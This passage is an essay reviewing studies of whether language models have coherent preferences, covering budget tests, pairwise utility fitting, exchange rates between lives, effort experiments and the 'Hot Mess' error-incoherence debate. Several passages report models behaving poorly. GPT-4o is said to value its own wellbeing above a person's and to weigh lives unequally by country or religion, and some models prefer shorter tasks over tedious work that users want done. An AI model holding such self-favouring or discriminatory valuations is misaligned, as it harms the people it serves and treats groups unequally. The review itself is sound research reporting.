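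Some of the mistakes were plainly dominated choices. Kimi K3 ordered another 80 units of a product when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse and had sold none for weeks. DeepSeek paid 35 yuan to visit a machine and add four items, although it had visited the same machine the day before and had made only about 5 yuan of gross profit there since. The models had a clear goal but often failed to check whether an action served it, so these mistakes don't suggest circular preferences.

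According to the argument from efficiency, a capable agent should notice its waste and remove it. GLM-5.3-Flash did so only briefly. On day 163 it tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when only three units were left, and it corrected the order after an error message. On day 168 it made the same four requests again. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning, though Shi and colleagues note that conditions in the simulation had also changed.

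An earlier test had a similar result. In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), models ran a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ever finished with more than that, and a rule-based program beat every model. GPT-6.1 Sol beat the stock-control program in all three of its vending-machine runs, which suggests that newer models are closing this gap.

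Models also have to budget their own thinking. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave models six problems to solve with one shared allowance of text or computer actions. This resembles the hospital's choice between treatments, with solved problems in place of lives. The researchers tested each model on the problems separately, then worked out how it could have divided the allowance to solve the most. The models did worse than this best division in 71 of 72 comparisons and matched it in the other.

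Some shortfall was inevitable, because the models didn't know in advance how hard each problem would be for them. But when the allowance was 80% of what they would normally use and they had no tools, three of the six models would have done better by giving each problem an equal share. This comparison somewhat overstates how well equal shares would have done, since it counts a problem as solved if any of several earlier attempts succeeded within its share. When the allowance was much tighter, the models missed problems they could have solved mostly because they had used too much of it on the others.

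### Goals, textbooks or rules of thumb?

A buyer who always spends half her budget on each of two goods also gets a perfect score on Afriat's test, because her choices maximise the product of the two amounts, whether or not she has ever thought about it. Always buying equal amounts of both goods passes too, and so does always spending everything on the first one. Passing neither requires reasoning nor shows that any took place, and *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* makes the same point about its worms.

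In the original tasks, GPT-3.5 spent more points on whatever was cheaper, so it wasn't just splitting them equally. But its choices would fit well with another rule, which is to divide the points in proportion to how much of each good a point buys. If a point buys three units of meat or one of tomatoes, the model splits its points 75 to 25. A model that does this at all prices maximises the sum of the square roots of the two amounts.

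Chen and colleagues estimated two numbers for each kind of task: the weight on one of the goods and the curvature of the utility function. The rule would make both exactly 0.5. In all four kinds of task, GPT's weights were between 0.50 and 0.51 and its curvatures between 0.47 and 0.52, while people's curvatures ranged from 0.33 to 0.98. It would be a strange coincidence if GPT had the same attitude to risk, waiting, strangers and meat. A model that copied the proportions in the question would produce these numbers without having any of those attitudes.

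Chen and colleagues suggest that the reworded prices were unfamiliar to GPT, so it defaulted to "50-50", a common phrase in texts about dividing things. Palmer (2025), of the Federal Reserve Board, found that most models favour equal splits when they divide money with someone else, and that hiding the social context makes them keep more. But if GPT had split every budget equally, it would have scored 1 rather than 0.698, so it must have switched between rules or chosen partly at random.

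An experiment could separate these explanations by changing the goal while keeping the prices the same. Suppose a model has $300, wheels cost $10 and bicycle frames cost $30:

| Instruction | Best purchase | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many bicycles as possible | 12 wheels and 6 frames, for 6 bicycles | 15 wheels and 5 frames, for 5 bicycles |
| Buy as many parts as possible | 30 wheels, for 30 parts | 15 wheels and 5 frames, for 20 parts |

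The experimenter would then reword the prices and replace wheels and frames with invented objects. A model that pursues goals efficiently should make the best purchase in every version. One that follows a rule of thumb will buy the same things whatever the instruction, and one that imitates textbooks should do well with bicycles or investment accounts but badly with objects it has never read about. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* proposes a similar check, using unusual gambles to test whether models are recognising famous examples.

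This would show whether a model can pursue a goal that someone gives it. To test whether the model has stable preferences of its own, the experimenter could leave out the instruction, estimate a utility function from purchases under one wording, and use that function to predict purchases under another. The prediction would have failed for GPT-3.5.

*EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the first experiment by changing the budget instead of the goal. Its agents buy information to answer questions. A local search costs 18 units and extensive research costs 260. GPT-5.4 bought extensive research in 0% of cases when its budget was too small for it, and in only 3% when the budget was large enough. In the main test, it bought extensive research for none of the 115 questions that required it.

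A utility function that put a very high value on unspent units would fit this behaviour. But the units were worth nothing to the user, who wanted the questions answered.

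## Language models asked to compare outcomes

A budget test covers only things with prices, which leaves out much of what an AI system might care about, such as poverty, elections or its own survival. Researchers can look for a utility function over such outcomes by asking a language model which of two described outcomes it prefers, and repeating this with many pairs. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this on a large scale and concluded that language models have coherent value systems, which become more coherent as the models become more capable. The argument from efficiency predicts this trend, though other causes could also produce it.

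### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

Mazeika and colleagues put together 500 outcomes, including "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. They tested 23 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o. In each question, they presented two outcomes as observations about the world and asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer. The model could answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and also asked it with the outcomes in reverse order.

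There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, so the researchers asked about only some of the pairs. They concentrated on outcomes that seemed close in value and that they had not yet compared often. The model's answers had no consequences, so economists call these preferences stated rather than revealed.

### Fitting numbers to choices

Suppose the outcomes are a horse, a kayak and $10. A model picks the horse over the kayak 69% of the time, and the kayak over the $10 84% of the time. To turn these percentages into utilities, we can imagine that whenever the model answers, each outcome gets a utility drawn at random from its own bell curve, and the model picks the higher one. If outcome x has an average utility of μₓ and a variance of σₓ², then

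P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Statisticians call this a Thurstonian model.

If every variance is ½, the square root of the sum of any two is 1. Since Φ(0.5) is 69%, the horse's average must be 0.5 higher than the kayak's. Since Φ(1) is 84%, the kayak's average must be 1 higher than the $10's. If we set the $10 at 0, the kayak is at 1 and the horse at 1.5.

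If these numbers are right, the model will pick the horse over the $10 about 93% of the time (Φ(1.5) ≈ 0.93). If it does, one set of utilities fits all three pairs. If it usually picks the $10 instead, its choices form a cycle, and no ranking fits all three pairs.

With 500 outcomes, a computer looks for the averages and variances that best match the answers. The researchers then test the results on pairs they left out of the fit. Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted utilities predicted these pairs more accurately for larger models.

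More capable models also had fewer cycles. In the largest, less than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle. Deciding each pair by a fair coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of answers form a cycle.

The researchers measured completeness by how decisively a model chose when they repeated a question and swapped the options. Larger models were more decisive. But a model that chooses each option half the time may be exactly indifferent or may have a preferential gap, and its score on this measure is the same in both cases.

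### Lotteries

The next test was whether the utility of a lottery equalled the average utility of its prizes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction guarantees this, because it uses lotteries to define utilities. The fitted utilities instead come from how often a model picks one outcome over another, so they could easily fail the test.

The two figures were closer together in larger models, whether or not the question stated the probabilities. For example, when no probabilities were given, the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" was roughly the average of the utilities of individual candidates winning, weighted by their chances. Across models, the discrepancy in such cases correlated at −0.68 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

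The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities predict answers in other formats, although the choices were still hypothetical.

### Ten lives for one

The best-known results concern human lives. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people:

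U(N) = a ln N + b

The researchers then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. By this calculation, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and the lives of about ten Christians for that of one atheist. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

An exchange rate of ten to one can come from a weak preference. Suppose a is 1 for two countries, and b is 2.3 lower for the second. Since ln 10 is about 2.3, ten lives in the second country have the same utility as one in the first. With the variances from the horse example, a model with these utilities would save one person in the first country rather than one in the second 99% of the time. If a is instead 0.1 and b differs by 0.23, the exchange rate is still ten to one, but the model would make that choice only 59% of the time. A model whose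 utilities depend little on the number of people can therefore have an extreme exchange rate while only slightly favouring one country.

The wording of the questions is another problem. A model that has to compare "implied states of the world" may treat a saved patient as a sign of how good a country's hospitals are. Its answer would then reflect more than the value of that patient's life.

In *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, the blogger Arctotherium applied a similar method to later models. Only Grok 4 Fast came close to valuing people of different races and sexes equally. Unequal rates are therefore not limited to GPT-4o, but the similar method may have the same problems.

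### Always choosing "A"

When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often picked "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into 50–50, and they found this made the fitted utilities much more accurate. But averaging would also help if the model simply had a habit of picking the first option, because it would cancel out that habit.

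The car example is better evidence. GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option was listed first when the choice was between a car and $3,000. It consistently chose the money when the sum was $10,000, and the car when the sum was $1,000. So it stopped answering "A" by habit once one option was clearly better.

This still doesn't show that GPT-4o was indifferent at $3,000. To rule out a preferential gap, the researchers would have needed to test a much smaller increase, for example to $3,001. Averaging over both orders gives 50–50 for both a preferential gap and indifference.

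### A model that may say "no preference"

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries using two rating scales. On the four-point scale, it had to favour one country or the other, and its answers produced a ranking. The five-point scale added "No preference" in the middle, which GPT-4o chose every time, so all 11 countries tied.

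The ranking may still mean something. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny favouring one country's people when asked outright. Developers train models to say that all lives are equal, but a model trained this way could still favour some people when it has to choose. However, the result undermines the claim that forced choices reveal what a model would do when it can decline to choose. We could test whether the model's neutral answers meant that it valued the outcomes equally or had no ranking of them by asking it to choose between ten lives in one country and eleven in another.

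Khan and colleagues found that other details of presentation also affected models' answers. They gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, then reversed the order of the answers or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted a model's average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human surveys (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). In another experiment, models rated job applicants' cover letters that differed in cultural style. Asking the models to give reasons before the rating significantly changed the results on three of the six cultural dimensions.

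By contrast, Mazeika and colleagues report that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put the questions after long pieces of code. Both findings can be right, because such changes may reverse a slight preference between two opinions or two cover letters without much affecting a ranking that runs from an asteroid strike to a fall in poverty.

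A model can also answer one kind of question consistently but be inconsistent across different kinds. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests for this in models that estimate a user's preferences, by checking whether one utility function, with money as the unit, fits all their numerical answers. As the title indicates, it doesn't. These models were judging someone else's preferences, so the result doesn't directly contradict the findings about models' own preferences.

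### One ranking or several?

In the horse example, the model picked the horse over the kayak 69% of the time and the kayak over the $10 84% of the time. If its inconsistencies are only random noise around one ranking, and the noise is equal for every outcome, it should pick the horse over the $10 at least 84% of the time. This condition is called strong stochastic transitivity.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this condition on seven open models. The models compared jokes by how funny they were, cities by population, and isotopes by half-life, and chose which of two people a runaway car should hit. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the choices violated the condition by more than noise could explain, and significant violations remained when the researchers analysed one wording and one order at a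 time. In one case, gpt-oss-20b would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that such a model draws on several rankings, each internally consistent. The company board was similar, since each of its three members had a consistent ranking but their majority votes formed a cycle. A fitted mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. Describing the choices in the car dilemmas took the equivalent of 4.9 rankings for DeepSeek-R1 14B, 2.6 for human respondents, and one for Gemma 4 31B.

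This doesn't directly refute Mazeika and colleagues, because their fitted model lets some outcomes have noisier utilities than others and so can violate strong stochastic transitivity with only one ranking. Suppose the horse's variance is 3.5 instead of ½, while the averages are still 1.5, 1 and 0. The model then gives the horse a 60% chance of being chosen over the kayak and a 77% chance of being chosen over the $10, which is below the kayak's 84% chance against the $10. But a single ranking can't explain a true circle like the one with the athlete, the executive and the old woman.

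A model whose answers reflect several rankings doesn't necessarily have several sets of values either. OLMo 3 7B's answers about the populations of American cities reflected the equivalent of 4.9 rankings, though only one order is correct. The model may have relied on different clues for different pairs, such as how famous a city is or which state it is in. A model could be inconsistent about moral questions for the same reason.

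Whether a model counts as consistent also depends on the standard. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) sets two standards for a model that compares violations of seven moral principles. The model's choices in every pair must agree with a single ranking at least half the time to meet the weaker standard, and at least 90% of the time to meet the stricter one. The model that preferred the horse to the kayak 69% of the time would meet only the weaker standard.

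### Choosing a task and doing it

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they picked. Some pairs were questions to answer, many of them from the website Quora, and others were work tasks from various occupations.

On the questions, more capable models again had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the probability of a cycle. Some of this came from weaker models, which often chose the option in a particular position, and that produces cycles. Without the six models with the strongest position bias, the correlation was −0.60. On the work tasks, after a similar exclusion, the correlation was only −0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance with 13 models.

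Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all the models, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. Someone who controlled the order of the options could exploit either kind of cycle. But if the cycles come from a habit of choosing by position, the trend may show only that better models lose this habit, not that they reconcile conflicting preferences. Wang and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Yamin and others that found only moderate coherence in models' revealed preferences.

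### Will a model work harder for what it prefers?

An agent that wants an outcome should make some effort to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman tested this on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They first repeated the pairwise comparisons with policies and with lives saved, which varied by country, religion and animal species. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fit, so the earlier finding of consistent choices holds for these newer models.

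They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate Chinese texts. They told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won a competition. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which entry was better without any information about the outcomes.

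| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won | Clear effects, out of 28 combinations of model and task |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| With or without a strong appeal for effort | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" or merely "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |

The models could therefore write better than they usually did, but they didn't do so for an outcome they preferred. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people made no difference, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote essays.

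The models might have ignored the sponsor because they treated the competition as fictional. But they didn't ignore every consequence, since their entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries from a version with no sponsor when the sponsor promised to fund something harmful. Training against harmful requests could explain that result even if the models have no general tendency to work for outcomes they prefer.

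Zhou and Ackerman also discuss an earlier study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. Utilities fitted to choices may therefore predict other choices and refusals without predicting effort. Like the function we wrote down for the twitching robot, they can accurately describe behaviour in the situations we used to find them but be of little use for predicting what the system will try to achieve elsewhere.

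### Random errors and systematic ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied a different kind of inconsistency. Their work, part of a research programme at Anthropic, asks whether advanced AI is more likely to fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by acting erratically. They gave models the same question many times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

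The bias is the distance between the average answer and the correct one, and the variance measures how much the answers spread around their own average. What they call "error-incoherence" is the variance divided by the error. Here are four models that try to answer a question whose correct answer is 10:

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
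| 12 or 16, equally often | 16 | 4 | 20 | 20% |
| 6 or 14, equally often | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| 9 or 11, equally often | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The researchers mainly used a version of this calculation for probabilities, since many of their tasks were multiple-choice tests.

This measure has little to do with whether preferences are consistent. The driver with circular preferences about cities gives the same answer every time someone offers him the same trip, so his variance is zero. An agent with a utility function may answer at random when two options are tied, so its variance can be above zero. Calculating the bias also requires a correct answer from outside the agent, whereas circular preferences are a fault by the agent's own standards.

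Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and models from the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They found that:

- Errors were more random on questions that took more reasoning or more actions. This held even for a single question. When they divided a model's attempts at it into longer and shorter halves, the longer attempts had more random errors, although they were about as accurate.
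- Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of both kinds. On easy questions their remaining errors were less random than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions the errors were slightly more random, but this trend was noisy.
- When they trained small networks to imitate a program that descends towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface, larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance.

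They conclude that advanced systems working on hard tasks are likely to fail in inconsistent ways that don't serve any stable goal.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, posted on LessWrong by the user RobertM in February 2026, objects that the measure can't support this. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent, even though it hardly ever goes wrong. The last row of the table has the same problem. RobertM also argues that the results on size tend to support the opposite conclusion. In another family of models, Gemma 3, the larger models' errors were less random on four of the five groups of questions. The small networks' bias came from a lack of skill, so it can't stand for a wrong goal.

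One of the researchers accepted some of this in a reply. The researcher said that "coherence" had caused confusion, that something like "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more exact, and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The paper now uses "error-incoherence".

Two other posts question the link with reasoning length. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't determine the conclusion. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies. Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty could explain the differences between questions. Difficulty can't explain the differences between attempts at the same question, but a long attempt may be a sign that the model had already gone wrong.

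A commenter on RobertM's post drew a distinction that matters more for the argument from efficiency. "Absolute coherence" is the ability to make many parts work together. "Relative coherence" is how well an agent uses its parts compared with what small rearrangements would achieve. The commenter thought Google had more relative coherence when it had fewer than ten employees, though it can do far more now. An agent that wastes nothing has high relative coherence, but a very capable agent may waste a lot and still achieve more than a simple one.

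### Did scarcity make the models consistent?

In most of these experiments, inconsistent choices didn't waste the models' resources. Answering "A" took as much text as answering "B", and there was no penalty for choices that went in a circle. More capable models tended to be more consistent, but they also differ from weaker ones in size, data and training, so comparing models can't show which of these is responsible.

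Knowledge might explain much of the trend. A model that knows the populations of American cities will rank them consistently, whether or not it has ever lost anything through inconsistency. Gemma 4 31B needed one ranking for the cities, while OLMo 3 7B needed nearly five. A model could likewise learn what people usually say about kayaks, poverty and asteroids.

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models also had more similar utilities, and they suspect this is because the models were trained on much of the same text. Efficiency alone wouldn't explain the similarity. The driver could stop wasting petrol by adopting any of six rankings of his three cities. In the same way, if each model had only removed the cycles in its own preferences, the models could have ended up with quite different rankings.

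Wang and colleagues studied behavior closer to saving resources. They let models choose between a task and a version twice as long, and measured effort in tokens, the pieces of text that a model produces. Models chose the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work of the same length, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. A model that chose only on the basis of saving tokens would have treated both kinds of work alike. The preference also conflicts with many users' wish for AI to take over tedious work.

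In the Hot Mess experiments, errors became less random when models had more resources. Larger reasoning budgets reduced error-incoherence slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced it further, because averaging divides the variance by the number of answers and leaves the bias unchanged. Averaging four independent answers from the model that answers 12 or 16 would reduce its error-incoherence from 20% to about 6%, but would use four times as much computing. These are errors rather than preferences, but the shopper with 100 items faced the same difficulty, since choosing consistently took more thought than she could give it. A shortage of computing could therefore make a model less consistent.

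An experimenter could measure the effect of scarcity on preferences by training copies of one model on the same tasks, with a different penalty per token for each copy. If the copies with higher penalties had fewer preference cycles (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) than other copies with equal test scores, scarcity would be the likely cause. If they had more cycles, they had probably saved tokens by using cruder rules.

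Developers can also change a model's preferences without making anything scarcer. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly, with language models playing people from American census data, and recorded how it voted on questions comparing two outcomes. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the assembly's answers on about 10,000 of these questions. On questions it hadn't seen, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.
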